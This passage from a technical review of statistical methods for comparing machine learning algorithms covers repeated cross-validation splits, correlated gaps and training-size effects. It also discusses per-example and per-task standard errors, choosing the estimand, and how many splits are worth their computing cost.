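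| 1,000 | 18.8% | 17.4% | B, by 1.4 points |

A SHARP test with enough power would correctly show that A is better at 400 examples. An analyst who then trained A on all 1,000 would have chosen the worse algorithm. Such a reversal is most likely when a simple model is compared with a flexible one, since flexible models usually need more data.

The loss of training data is a more serious problem than any loss of precision. Every repetition of SHARP still tests both algorithms on all 1,000 examples, so the average gap is roughly as precise as the one from ordinary cross-validation. But because the algorithms train on less data, the gap being estimated may be different.

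An 80/20 split has a milder form of the same problem. Dietterich accepted smaller training sets in the 5×2 test to get large test parts and separate training parts. An analyst can partly check whether training set size matters by also running ordinary cross-validation and comparing the average gap at 800 examples with the average gap at 400. If the two are similar, the SHARP result probably carries over. If they have opposite signs, the analyst shouldn't use the SHARP result to choose an algorithm for the full dataset.

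Xue, Cao and colleagues (2023) try to reduce the problem in *We Need to Talk About Reproducibility in NLP Model Comparison*. They divide the data into four blocks and use all three ways of splitting the blocks into two pairs, so each example is predicted by three models, each trained on a different pair of the other three blocks. A majority vote of the three models draws on three-quarters of the dataset, and its expected gap can be closer to the gap at the full training size. The vote helps if the gap grows with more data. If the gap shrinks, they prefer the plain average of the six results. Since analysts rarely know which case applies, they use whichever estimate favors the presumed winner more. This makes a correct conclusion easier to reproduce, but it biases the estimate toward the presumed winner, so the estimate is unsuitable for testing whether the algorithms differ. Xue and colleagues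 also assume that whichever algorithm is better at half the training size is also better at the full size, which rules out reversals like the one in the table.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that SHARP may not reflect how two algorithms compare at the full sample size, and that the loss can matter when data are scarce. Very small datasets can also make the procedure impractical. In their experiments with handwritten digits, they left out datasets of 100 examples because, after halving, they couldn't guarantee that every test part would contain all ten digits.

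They reply that SHARP should be the default for a single dataset, but that the corrected t-test is a reasonable alternative, especially for small samples. The corrected test keeps the larger training sets of ordinary cross-validation and needs no new splits, but the analyst again has to assume a value for ρ.

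## Counting test examples instead of splits

SHARP avoids assuming a value for ρ, but it gives up half of the training data. An analyst who wants to keep ordinary 80/20 splits can also avoid the assumption by counting test examples instead of splits. A dataset of 1,000 independently collected examples contains 1,000 independent observations, however often an analyst splits it. The results for one example in different splits are repeated measurements of that example.

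Counting test examples works with a single dataset and needs no special splits. But the same examples also train the models, and the spread of the test results doesn't show all of the influence they have through training.

### One average per example

The analyst takes three steps:

1. Score both algorithms on every test example in every split, and record the difference for each example.
2. Average each example's differences over the splits that tested it.
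3. Run a t-test, a signed-rank test or a bootstrap on these averages, with one observation per example.

When the metric is accuracy, the difference on one example is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an example is in the test set in ten of the fifty splits. If only A is right in six of those ten and only B is right in one, the example's average difference is (6 − 1)/10 = +0.5.

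The standard error of the overall gap is the standard deviation of the averages divided by √n, where n is the number of examples. In the running example, a gap on 200 test examples has a standard deviation of 2 points. If training has no influence, the differences on single examples have a variance of 200 × 0.02² = 0.08, roughly what two similar models produce when exactly one of them is right on 8% of the examples. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is √(0.08/1,000), or 0.89 points. This is the sampling error calculated earlier, which is missing from the spread of the fifty gaps. The spread between examples includes it because it reflects how much the overall gap depends on which examples happened to be in the dataset.

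Averaging by example also improves the estimate slightly, because every example then counts equally no matter how many splits tested it. To a first approximation, this removes most of the extra 8% of variance that fifty random splits have compared with cross-validation. The analyst has to leave out any example that no split tested, but fifty splits will almost certainly test every example.

### Why pooling the predictions is worse

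Fifty splits with 200 test examples each give 10,000 differences, and an analyst could easily skip the second step and mistakenly run the statistical test on all of them. The mean hardly changes, but the test now uses a sample size of 10,000, though the dataset has only 1,000 examples.

If the models made the same predictions about an example in every split, pooling would be like copying each observation ten times. The standard error would be 0.28 points instead of 0.89, and more splits would push it toward zero. In practice, some predictions change with the training set, so the ten results are not exact copies. But if two results for the same example have a correlation of 0.5, the pooled standard error is still too small by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 2.3, and the test produces far too many false positives.

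Pooling also causes problems for ranking scores, because it compares one model's prediction for a patient with another model's prediction for a different patient, and the two models may use different scales. But the mistake in the sample size arises only with repeated splits. A single cross-validation tests every example once, so its pooled results contain one observation per example.

### People, molecules and other units

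One observation per example is still too many if the examples come in groups. *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) tested five facial expression recognition systems on photographs of 171 adults. Each person posed for 12 photographs, so Wang counted people instead of photographs.

All five systems were less accurate on older faces. To find out why, Wang retrained only the final layer of each network on photographs of 36 people. Wang trained one version on young people, one on older people and one on an equal mix, then tested all three on the same older people, none of whom were in the training data. Wang repeated this over twenty random splits, averaged each older person's accuracy over the splits that tested that person, and then bootstrapped over people. Training on older faces raised accuracy by 6.1 to 13.7 points, depending on the network. The 95% interval for the smallest gain was 3.8 to 8.3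 points.

The database contains only 57 older adults. Training on 36 of them leaves 21 for testing, so twenty splits test each person about seven times. To check how this reuse affects a significance test, Wang simulated data with no true effect. A signed-rank test on the twenty splits was significant in 25% of the simulated datasets, while the test on people was significant in 3%. For a t-test on normally distributed gaps, a false positive rate of 25% with twenty splits corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.1. This is one simulation of one design, but the result for splits agrees with the theory, and the test on people was slightly conservative.

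Chemists face a similar grouping problem, because molecules built around the same core structure, or scaffold, tend to behave alike. In *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks*, Talkhan, Abdelbaky and Omara (2026) compared models on seven datasets by redrawing the test set 10,000 times, taking whole scaffold groups each time. They recalculated the scores for every redraw, so the method also works for scores that are not simple averages over examples. They ran these tests on one published split. For ten more splits, they reported only how many favored each side, "as a measure of stability, not significance."

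Their results also illustrate the value of more test examples. On the published solubility test set, a model called TabFM had an error 0.051 lower than a random forest's, but the gap was not significant. Talkhan and colleagues then applied the same trained models to 6,954 molecules from another source and found a significant gap of 0.079 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.129). The true gap may differ between the two sources, but the models were the same, so the second result did not come from extra training data or splits.

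### When the averages behave as if they were independent

The examples are independent, but their results are not quite independent, because each result also depends on models that other examples trained. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, examine when this matters. They start from a confidence interval that they published with a fourth author in 2020. For one K-fold cross-validation, the 95% interval is:

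mean difference ± 1.96 × s/√n

Here s² is the variance of the differences within a fold, averaged over the folds. The interval is for the average true gap between the models trained during cross-validation, not the expected gap between the two algorithms.

In large samples, the interval is valid if the comparison is stable. Stable means that replacing one training example and retraining barely changes the result on a test example, apart from any shift shared by all test examples. A shared shift doesn't matter because the true gap of the trained models moves by the same amount. When the comparison is stable, the K trained models behave almost like one fixed model, and the results on different test examples are almost independent.

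The changes need to be small relative to how much the results vary between examples. Let m be the number of training examples, S the average squared change from replacing one of them, and V, as before, the variance of the test influence between examples. The condition is that mS/V approaches zero as the dataset grows. The factor m is there because any of the m training examples could have been different.

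For a single algorithm, V is the variance of its loss across examples. V usually stays well above zero because some examples are harder to predict than others, so many common algorithms meet the condition. When two algorithms are compared, V is the variance of the difference between their losses, and V can shrink toward zero as the algorithms become more alike.

### Two stable algorithms with an unstable difference

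Bayle and colleagues prove that the difference between two stable algorithms can be unstable. Their example compares two versions of the Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients and sets weak ones to exactly zero. One version's penalty is proportional to √m, and the other's is larger by a fixed amount. With more data, both versions converge to the same predictions. V shrinks in proportion to 1/m², but S shrinks no faster than 1/(m²√m). The ratio mS/V therefore grows at least as fast as √m, so more data makes the problem worse.

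The trouble comes from variables that have no real effect on the outcome. It is easiest to see in soft-thresholding, a close relative of the Lasso that Bayle and colleagues also analyze. Soft-thresholding moves each ordinary regression coefficient toward zero by a fixed amount, the threshold, and sets coefficients smaller in magnitude than the threshold to zero. The two versions' thresholds differ by about 1/m.

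If a variable has a real effect, its coefficient is far above both thresholds. The two versions then differ by 1/m on that coefficient whatever the training set, so replacing one example doesn't change the difference. A variable with no effect has an estimated coefficient of about 1/√m, which is also the size of the thresholds. Replacing one example moves this coefficient by about 1/m, which pushes it across a threshold with a probability of about 1/√m. The difference between the two versions then changes by about 1/m, which is as large as the difference itself. Squaring this change and multiplying by the probability gives 1/(m²√m), the rate for S.

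Bayle and colleagues tested the confidence intervals on simulated datasets with ten variables, six of which had no effect, using ten-fold cross-validation on 100 to 100,000 examples. At the largest size, intervals for the error of a single Lasso contained the true value as often as they should at every confidence level. Intervals for the difference in error between two Lassos contained the true difference far less often. Those intervals used the true value of V, whereas an analyst would in practice use the estimate s², which was larger than V but still too small to give a valid interval. Choosing the penalty by a further cross-validation inside each training set, as many analysts do, led to the same conclusion.

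Some comparisons avoid this failure. In the same simulations, the comparison was stable for two ridge regressions, which shrink coefficients without setting any to zero, and for soft-thresholding when every variable had a real effect. Bayle and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of algorithm. A comparison between a regression and an ensemble of trees is less likely to fail this way, because the two usually keep making different predictions and V stays well above zero. The risk is greatest when a researcher tests a small change to an existing method. In that case, the gap is also likely to be small and the conclusion most sensitive to the width of the interval.

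Bayle and colleagues also give an interval that remains valid for an unstable comparison, as long as each algorithm is stable on its own. The analyst calculates a 97.5% interval for each algorithm's score. The gap's lower limit is A's lower limit minus B's upper limit, and its upper limit is A's upper limit minus B's lower limit. The chance that either interval misses the true score is at most 5%, so the gap's interval has at least 95% coverage.

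Its drawback is that it gives up the benefit of pairing. In the running example, if both models are about 80% accurate, the combined interval extends about 5.7 points on either side of the gap, compared with about 1.8 points for the paired interval. With the wider interval, we can rarely tell whether a small modification helps.

### Intervals for averages over many splits

The 2020 interval applies to one cross-validation, but many analysts repeat the splitting. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves that averages over random splits or repeated cross-validations are also approximately normal in large samples. The proof's only stability requirement is that the trained model converges to some limit as the dataset grows, however slowly, which makes it suitable for random forests and neural networks. Fava's intervals are also for the models actually trained.

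In Fava's theorem, the variance for repeated cross-validation is the per-example variance divided by n, however many repetitions there are. For K random splits with a test fraction of q, the variance is larger by a factor of (1/q + K − 1)/K. For fifty 80/20 splits this factor is 1.08, which is the extra 8% of variance mentioned above. Using simulations and household data from Ghana, Fava found that repeated cross-validation was better than earlier methods at detecting whether a model could predict poverty 13 years ahead.

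Comparisons of two models are again an exception, and Fava warns that intervals based on the normal distribution may be too narrow for them. If both models converge to the same predictions, the variance in the theorem approaches zero, leaving only the small, correlated variation from training, which the theorem doesn't describe. Fava develops a separate method for comparing two models that accounts for the dependence between splits.

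### The influence of training that the averages miss

Someone choosing an algorithm to train on new data needs an interval for the algorithms, not for the models trained in one cross-validation. An interval computed from per-example averages can leave out part of the variance relevant to that choice, even when the comparison is stable.

If a few odd training examples make B learn badly, many of the averages shift in A's favor together, but their spread hardly changes. Bootstrapping the averages doesn't help, because it resamples existing results without retraining the models.

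O'Connell and Speiser calculate that the variance of a cross-validated gap is approximately (V + T + 2C)/n, where T is the variance of an example's influence through training and C is the covariance of its two influences. The spread between per-example results estimates only V/n. If T is half of V, the resulting standard error is 82% of the true one when C is zero, 73% when C is 0.2V, and 105% when C is −0.3V. The corrected t-test has errors of a similar size under the same assumptions, although it calculates its standard error in a completely different way.

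The missing terms can be large. In one of O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, a simple model predicted a yes-or-no outcome by averaging the outcomes of nearby training examples. With the Brier score, the training terms made up 45% of the first-order variance. A standard error that left them out would be 74% of the correct size, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the expected score only about 85% of the time. The 45% is for one model's score, and the share for a gap between two models could be larger or smaller.

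The training terms become negligible in large samples if the algorithms minimize the same smooth loss that the analyst reports. Otherwise, an analyst who wants to include these terms has to retrain the models. One recent method reweights the examples at random and reruns the whole procedure for each set of weights. O'Connell and Speiser point out that this method needs thousands of fits to keep its random error small.

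### Repeated runs on fixed tasks

Language models and agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) often give different answers to the same question, so researchers run each benchmark task several times. This creates the same counting problem, with tasks in place of examples and runs in place of the splits that test them. But nobody retrains the model between runs, so the training terms are zero and stability doesn't matter. If the tasks are independent, the per-task averages are independent too.

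Milletarì and Kundu (2026) illustrate this in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* with a simulated agent that attempts 20 tasks 100 times each. They drew the agent's chance of success on each task at random between 0 and 1. After the first 20 runs of each task, the agent had succeeded in 48% of its attempts. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they treated the tasks as the observations, but only 2.5 when they pooled all 400 attempts.

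Their formula shows why the two figures keep moving apart. Let M be the number of tasks, N the number of runs of each, τ² the variance of the true success rate between tasks, and w the average variance of a single run on a given task. Then:

variance of the mean success rate = (τ² + w/N)/M

More runs reduce only the second term. In this simulation τ² is 1/12 and w is 1/6, which gives the following expected values:

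| Runs of each of 20 tasks | True standard error (points) | Pooled standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 6.5 | 0 |

The pooled figure of 2.5 points would be correct for 400 different tasks attempted once each. Two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 1/3 here, so repeated runs of one task can never provide more information than single attempts at three new tasks. All 2,000 runs together provide about as much information as single attempts at 59 different tasks.

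The larger standard error applies when we want to know how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind. If only these 20 tasks matter, τ² drops out, and more runs can make the estimate as precise as we want. For these fixed tasks, Milletarì and Kundu give a standard error of 2.0 points after 20 runs. The task-level standard error assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a larger population. Milletarì and Kundu note that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model.

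To compare two agents, the analyst runs both on the same tasks, calculates the gap in success rate on each task, and tests those gaps. Milletarì and Kundu compare a language model before and after further training with reinforcement learning. On 104 banking customer support tasks, the success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, and they report a standard error of 1.2 points for the 14.5-point gap.

The reported standard error of 1.2 points looks too small for a claim about new tasks. Judging from the standard errors reported for each model separately, run-to-run noise alone would produce about that much with twenty runs of each task. The same calculation reproduces the reported figures for the other four business settings in the benchmark. The 1.2 points therefore seems to reflect uncertainty about the gap on these 104 tasks only. Further training raised the observed success rate on 69 of them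 and lowered it on 28, so the true gap probably varies between tasks. If it varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for new tasks would be about 2.3 points, nearly twice the reported figure but still small compared with an improvement of 14.5 points.

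## Which question the comparison answers

The 104 banking tasks had two defensible standard errors, one for those tasks and one for new tasks of the same kind. Comparing models over repeated splits requires a similar choice. People who disagree about how to count fifty gaps are often answering different questions without saying so.

*A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) sorts the questions by which factors are fixed and which are random, a distinction from experimental design. A fixed factor has values the experimenter specifically cares about, such as the two algorithms. A random factor has values that were drawn by chance, and the experimenter wants to generalize beyond them. The standard error has to include the variation from the random factors.

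| Question | Fixed | Random | Suitable count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two trained models is better? | The models | Test examples | Examples in a separate test set |
| Which algorithm is better on this kind of data, at this training size? | The algorithms and the source of the data | Training and test examples | Splits with a correction for ρ, or independent halves |
| Which algorithm is better on new datasets? | The algorithms | Datasets, and the examples in them | One average per dataset |

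Per-example averages from cross-validation fall between the first two rows, because their usual confidence interval is for the models trained during cross-validation.

### Sixty gaps from six datasets

Suppose a laboratory compares algorithms A and B on six datasets, using ten random 80/20 splits of each. The mean gaps are +1.2, +0.8, −0.4, +2.0, +0.3 and −0.3 points, and their average is 0.6. On every dataset the ten gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The laboratory can calculate at least four standard errors for that 0.6:

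| What the calculation treats as random | Calculation | Standard error (points) | Mean gap divided by it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the way these six files are divided | 1.0/√60 | 0.13 | 4.6 | below 0.0001 |
| Sixty gaps, as if independent | 1.28/√60 | 0.165 | 3.63 | 0.0006 |
| The examples in these six datasets | 1.0 × √(1/10 + 0.25)/√6 | 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| The datasets themselves | 0.92/√6 | 0.38 | 1.59 | 0.17 |

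The first row correctly shows that A would stay ahead if the laboratory divided the same six files in every possible way. This is rarely what people want to know, because the laboratory already has the right answer for every example in those files.

For the second row, the analyst pools all sixty gaps. Their squared distances from 0.6 add up to 96.6, of which 54 comes from variation within datasets and 42.6 from differences between the dataset means. Dividing by 59 gives a variance of 1.64 and a standard deviation of 1.28. The resulting standard error of 0.165 would be about right for sixty different datasets with one split each. The laboratory has six datasets, so this row, which is the easiest to produce by accident, is the only one that matches no question the laboratory could have asked.

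The third row uses the corrected standard error, which is 0.59 points for each dataset's mean gap. The datasets are independent, so the standard error of the average over all six is 0.59/√6, or 0.24 points. The 95% interval for the average gap runs from about 0.1 to 1.1 points, so the laboratory may conclude that A beats B on average over these six kinds of data when both algorithms train on 80% as many examples as the laboratory has.

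That conclusion is about the average over six datasets, and B led on two of them. When each dataset is tested separately, only the fourth gives a significant result (p = 0.008). The conclusion also depends on assuming that ρ is 0.2. With ρ = 0.34, the highest value in the earlier table of possible errors, the standard error would be 0.32 and p would be 0.07.

For the last row, the analyst uses only the six means. Their squared distances from 0.6 are 0.36, 0.04, 1.00, 1.96, 0.09 and 0.81, which add up to 4.26. Dividing by 5 gives a variance of 0.85, so the standard deviation is 0.92 and the standard error is 0.38. The 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.6. A signed-rank test gives p = 0.25, which is even weaker evidence than the t-test gives. The laboratory can report that A was ahead by 0.6 points on average, but it can't claim that A would be ahead on average over other datasets.

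The last two rows differ because the algorithms' true gap varies from dataset to dataset. Measurement error within a dataset accounts for about 0.35 of the 0.85 variance between the means. The other 0.50 suggests that the true gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If the true gaps are normally distributed and A's average advantage really is 0.6 points, B would still be better on roughly one new dataset in five.

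Someone starting work on a new dataset may care more about that one-in-five chance than about any of the p-values. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, proposes the probability that an algorithm wins on a future dataset as the natural target for benchmark studies, and points out that a significant difference on the datasets at hand doesn't imply that the same algorithm will win on the next one.

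*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes a similar series of progressively broader questions for a different design, in which researchers train each method several times and score every run on one shared test set. More runs give a more precise estimate of the gap on that test set. But if the test set happens to contain examples that suit A, more runs won't reduce A's extra advantage, and the spread between runs won't reveal it. Resampling the test examples can show how large this effect might be, but researchers need several benchmarks, or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise, to tell whether the benchmark itself was an odd choice.

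Knopov and Shvai think that most benchmark comparisons are about the gap on the given test collection, and they adopt that reading for their case study. This is reasonable when authors state it. Concluding that "our method outperforms the baseline" without naming the test collection can lead readers to assume the broadest claim.

### Two models that already exist

None of those four standard errors helps someone choose between two trained models. The sixty splits produced 120 trained models, which probably don't include those two. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani prove a related result in *Cross-validation* (2021). For the linear models they analyze, cross-validation estimates the average error over many training sets, but it poorly predicts whether the model fitted to this particular dataset has lower or higher error than that average.

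If there is a separate test set, Dietterich recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the examples on which exactly one model is right. Suppose the test set has 200 examples. Model A alone is right on 10 of them and model B alone on 6, so A leads by 2 points. The test statistic is:

(|10 − 6| − 1)²/(10 + 6) = 0.56

The statistic must be at least 3.84 to be significant, so this lead could easily be chance (p = 0.45). With 5,000 test examples and the same rates of disagreement, the counts would be 250 and 150 and the statistic would be 24.5, which is very strong evidence. Adding new splits can't strengthen the evidence in this way, because new models are trained for each split.

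Related test examples still have to be grouped. Williams compares four trained classifiers that judge whether a given mouse is visible in a given second of video. The test set has 20,343 examples, one per mouse per second, but Williams counts only 176 observations, one for each mouse in each clip.

People who buy access to a model or judge a competition are in the same position. Bouthillier and colleagues exclude these cases from their recommendations in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* because the test data are the only remaining source of variation.

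A dataset may be too small to set aside examples for a separate test. Dietterich writes that there is then no direct way to tell which of the two models is better. The usual substitute is to find out which algorithm tends to produce the better model from that much data, and to use the model it produced. This is sensible, but the p-value then applies to the comparison of the algorithms, and the particular model could still be worse than the ones its algorithm usually produces.

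### At which training size

A claim that one algorithm is more accurate than another is incomplete unless it states the size of the training set. Eve and colleagues compared image-recognition networks on PatchCamelyon, a collection of small images of lymph node tissue, some of which contain cancer. With 24 training images, DenseNet121 was on average 2.6 points more accurate than MobileNetV2. With 240 images, MobileNetV2 was ahead by 0.9 points. Both differences were statistically significant over fifty repetitions with newly drawn data. With 640 images, the difference was no longer significant.

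Two laboratories could therefore publish opposite conclusions about these networks and both be right. The same could happen in one laboratory that applies two tests to one dataset, if the tests train models on different amounts of data. Nadeau and Bengio faced this problem in *Inference for the Generalization Error* when they compared their corrected test with Dietterich's 5×2 test on datasets of 300 examples. The 5×2 test trains models on 150 examples, whereas the corrected test would normally use many more. To make both tests address the same quantity, they trained on 150 examples in each case and discarded 40% of the data for the corrected test.

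### The mean gap and the share of splits won

Even when analysts agree on the datasets and the training size, they can define "better" as having a higher average score or as winning more often. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, both definitions favor the same algorithm. In the laboratory's example, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, A would win about 62% of a dataset's splits if the mean gap were 0.3 points and about 98% if it were 2.0 points.

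The two criteria can disagree when one algorithm occasionally fails badly. Eve and colleagues found a real case in predicting the ratings of Yelp reviews, from one to five stars. They adapted two existing language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to this task with 3,000 reviews for training and validation. They repeated the experiment fifty times, each time with a new sample of reviews and twenty random splits. They also scored every trained model on 600,000 other reviews to measure its accuracy almost exactly.

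BERT's accuracy averaged 0.56 points higher than XLM-RoBERTa's (p = 0.037 over the fifty repetitions), but XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70% to 85% of the comparisons based on a single split. XLM-RoBERTa was usually slightly better, but some of its training runs failed, and their very low scores pulled its average below BERT's.

A single split put BERT first in 24% of the repetitions, the average of five splits in 30%, and the average of twenty in 56%. Twenty splits will often include at least one of the failures that a single split is likely to miss. The increase from one split to twenty is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025). But 56% is only 28 of the fifty repetitions, so an analyst with one dataset and twenty splits would still have had little better than an even chance of finding the order of the means.

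When the single split had a larger test set, BERT came first even less often, in at most 18% of repetitions. This is because a larger test set shows more accurately which of two particular trained models is better, and that was usually XLM-RoBERTa. The single split was therefore a good guide to which model wins in a typical run, but not to which has the better mean.

Which of the two matters depends on what happens after a failed run. The mean is the better guide for someone who trains once and uses the result unchecked, because they would end up using the failed model. Someone who would notice a terrible validation score and train again may prefer XLM-RoBERTa, but then the restart rule is part of the learning algorithm and should be applied inside every split. With the rule included, the mean would describe the procedure that person intends to use, and the disagreement might disappear.

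Counting wins avoids the need for a common scale across datasets, but it has a drawback when there are more than two models. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows that a model's average win rate can fall while its own scores stay the same, because a competitor trained specifically for one dataset has moved above it. A model's mean score doesn't depend on the other models in the comparison.

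Counting only first places also discards information. In one of Painsky's examples, an algorithm finishes first on one dataset and second on four, while another finishes first on two and third on three. Painsky uses all the finishing positions to estimate an algorithm's chance of winning on the next dataset, reasoning that an algorithm with many second places is often close to winning.

### The probability of outperforming

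In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues proposed using the share of wins as the criterion for comparing models. They define the probability of outperforming as the chance that A scores higher than B when both run on the same random split and everything else that can vary is also drawn at random. The analyst estimates this probability by the fraction of splits that A wins and uses a bootstrap to compute a confidence interval.

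Bouthillier and colleagues accept A as better if the interval for the share of splits it wins has a lower end above 50%, so that chance is an unlikely explanation, and an upper end above 75%, so that the advantage could be large enough to matter. If A wins 34 of 50 splits (68%), the interval is about 55% to 81% and A passes. If A wins 340 of 500, the share is the same but the interval is about 64% to 72%, and A fails because its advantage is now clearly below the threshold. The 75% threshold is a convention they chose because it worked well in their five case studies.

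If the gaps are normally distributed, a model needs a mean gap of about 0.67 standard deviations to win 75% of splits. In the laboratory's example, A would exceed that threshold on the datasets with gaps of 1.2, 0.8 and 2.0 points and fall short on the other three.

Bouthillier and colleagues tested their criterion on simulated results from fifty splits and compared it with two common habits:

| Rule for declaring A better | False positives | Meaningful improvements missed |
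|---|---|---|
| A scores higher by a set margin in one run | about 10% | about 75% |
| A's average is higher by the same margin | below 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

The table makes averages look much worse than they are. The averaging rule used a preset margin of about twice the standard deviation of a single score. Bouthillier and colleagues chose this margin to match typical published improvements. If the two algorithms' scores vary independently, an algorithm whose average lead equals the margin wins about 92% of splits. The rule was therefore bound to miss most algorithms that win between 75% and 90% of splits, which the simulation counted as meaningful improvements. Bouthillier and colleagues identify the margin as the main problem and note that a t-test on the averages would adjust the margin to the noise.

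The simulation also drew the scores from normal distributions, so the algorithm with the higher mean always had the higher chance of winning. So it can't show which criterion is preferable in a case like Yelp, where the probability of outperforming would probably favor XLM-RoBERTa. An analyst worried about failed runs would consider that wrong.

Counting wins does not avoid the problem of correlated splits either. A bootstrap that resamples individual splits gives an interval for the share of wins over all splits of this dataset. That interval is too narrow for a claim about new data.

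### Naming the target before choosing the test

*The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics textbook, gives this rule for all data analysis: "A dataset does not determine its own estimand", where the estimand is the quantity that the analysis is meant to estimate. The analyst has to name it, preferably before seeing any results. Otherwise the laboratory with six datasets could calculate both p = 0.02 and p = 0.17 and then claim that its question had always been about those six datasets, because that question gives the smaller p-value.

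One sentence is usually enough to state the question. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) defines its target as the average accuracy of the whole procedure, including model selection, if researchers applied it to a new survey sample of the same size and tested the resulting model on further new observations. That definition fixes the population and the training size, and it rules out a standard error based only on redividing the existing sample. For a comparison of two algorithms, the definition would also need to specify whether the target is the mean gap or the share of wins.

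The analyst should also say whether the aim is to choose an algorithm or to establish that one is better. In the PatchCamelyon experiments with 640 training images, WideResNet101 had a worse average over twenty splits than both of its rivals in all fifty repetitions. The difference was significant under the corrected t-test in only 32% of repetitions against one rival and 26% against the other. The averages were therefore enough to avoid the worst network every time, but an analyst who required a significant result would usually have reported no difference.

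Once analysts agree on which question they are asking, they have no reason to pool the sixty gaps, and their remaining disagreements are narrower. If they want to know about new datasets, they may still disagree about whether the six benchmark datasets resemble a random sample. If they care about a single dataset, they may disagree about ρ, or about whether estimating it is worth giving up half the training data.

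## How many splits repay their cost

Every extra split requires another training run for each algorithm, so analysts want to know when to stop. The usual advice follows from setting ρ to the test fraction. With 80/20 splits, the variance of an average over K splits is then σ²(0.2 + 0.8/K). Five splits reduce it to 0.36σ², less than twice the 0.2σ² it approaches as K grows. Five splits also test each example once on average, and by this reasoning most further computing is wasted.

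Eve and colleagues disagree and advise researchers to "split repeatedly", because precision kept improving well beyond five splits in their experiments. Many researchers stop much earlier. Eve and colleagues cite a count of 10,963 healthcare studies, of which fewer than 14% reported any cross-validation.

### The case against repetition

Some critics think that repetition is misleading as well as wasteful, because it makes an estimate look more trustworthy than it is. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012), in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, argue that repetition brings the estimate closer to the average over all possible cross-validations of the dataset. An analyst who plans to use the model trained on the whole dataset needs to know that model's accuracy in the population, and the two numbers may not be close.

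They tested this on nine large public datasets, treating each as a population. They drew a small sample from each, trained a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier on it, and estimated the accuracy of both by ten-fold cross-validation. They then measured both models' true accuracy on the rest of the dataset. The table counts how many of the eighteen 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy. The last column gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy for the samples of 200.

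| Runs of ten-fold cross-validation | Correct intervals, 200 examples | Correct intervals, 1,000 examples | Average error, 200 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 2 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 2.9 |

Thirty runs made the intervals 5.5 times narrower but the estimates only about a fifth more accurate, and all of the improvement in accuracy came from the first ten runs. The widths match a formula that counts thirty tests of the same 200 examples as 6,000 independent tests, which is the pooling mistake described earlier. Bias added to the misses, because ten-fold cross-validation trains on only 180 of the 200 examples. In 13 of the 16 misses after thirty runs, the true accuracy was above the interval.

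The experiment is strong evidence against those intervals but much weaker evidence against repetition, which made the estimates somewhat better. The target was also the accuracy of one particular trained model, which cross-validation estimates poorly. The difference between two algorithms at a stated training size is easier to estimate.

### Sample gain

Eve and colleagues measure the benefit of using K splits by the sample gain, which is how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. If each test set has 200 examples and the gain is 5, averaging over the splits gives a score as precise as a single split with 1,000 test examples would.

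"Precise" here means only having low evaluation noise, the error that comes from testing a model on a limited number of examples. Eve and colleagues calculate this noise by subtracting each trained model's true score from its test score. Sample gain describes how much repetition reduces the noise.

Measuring it takes far more labeled data than a small benchmark has, so they start from a large dataset and divide it into three parts:

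- The study set stands in for the small benchmark. They split it repeatedly into training and test parts.
- The outer set supplies extra test examples, so that they can enlarge the test set of a single split step by step.
- The benchmarking set is large enough to give each trained model's true score almost exactly. It has 244,912 images for PatchCamelyon and 600,000 reviews for Yelp.

They repeat the whole procedure with newly drawn study sets, fifty times on real data and 1,000 times in simulations. They then compare the variance of the evaluation noise for the average of K splits with that of a single split, and enlarge the single split's test set until the variances match.

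The next table gives the gains for 80/20 splits. The simulated task is a regression with 1,000 training examples, and the random-features model is a ridge regression on fifty random transformations of the inputs. The image networks used 400 images and the language models used 1,000 reviews, including the validation examples.

| Data | Algorithm | 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
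| Simulated | Ridge regression | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Simulated | Randomized decision trees | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Simulated | Small neural network | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Simulated | Random features | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| PatchCamelyon | DenseNet121 | 4.7 | 7.8 | |
| PatchCamelyon | MobileNetV2 | 4.6 | 7.6 | |
| PatchCamelyon | WideResNet101 | 5.3 | 11.1 | |
| Yelp | BERT | 3.7 | 7.4 | |
| Yelp | XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 11.1 | |
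| Yelp | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 6.1 | |

The gain levels off near 5 for ridge regression and the decision trees, as the usual advice predicts, but five random splits were too few even for them. Going to twenty raised their gain by around half. For the other algorithms, the gain went well past 5. More splits bring diminishing returns for every algorithm. Ridge regression, for example, needed 180 more training runs to raise its gain from 4.1 to 4.8.

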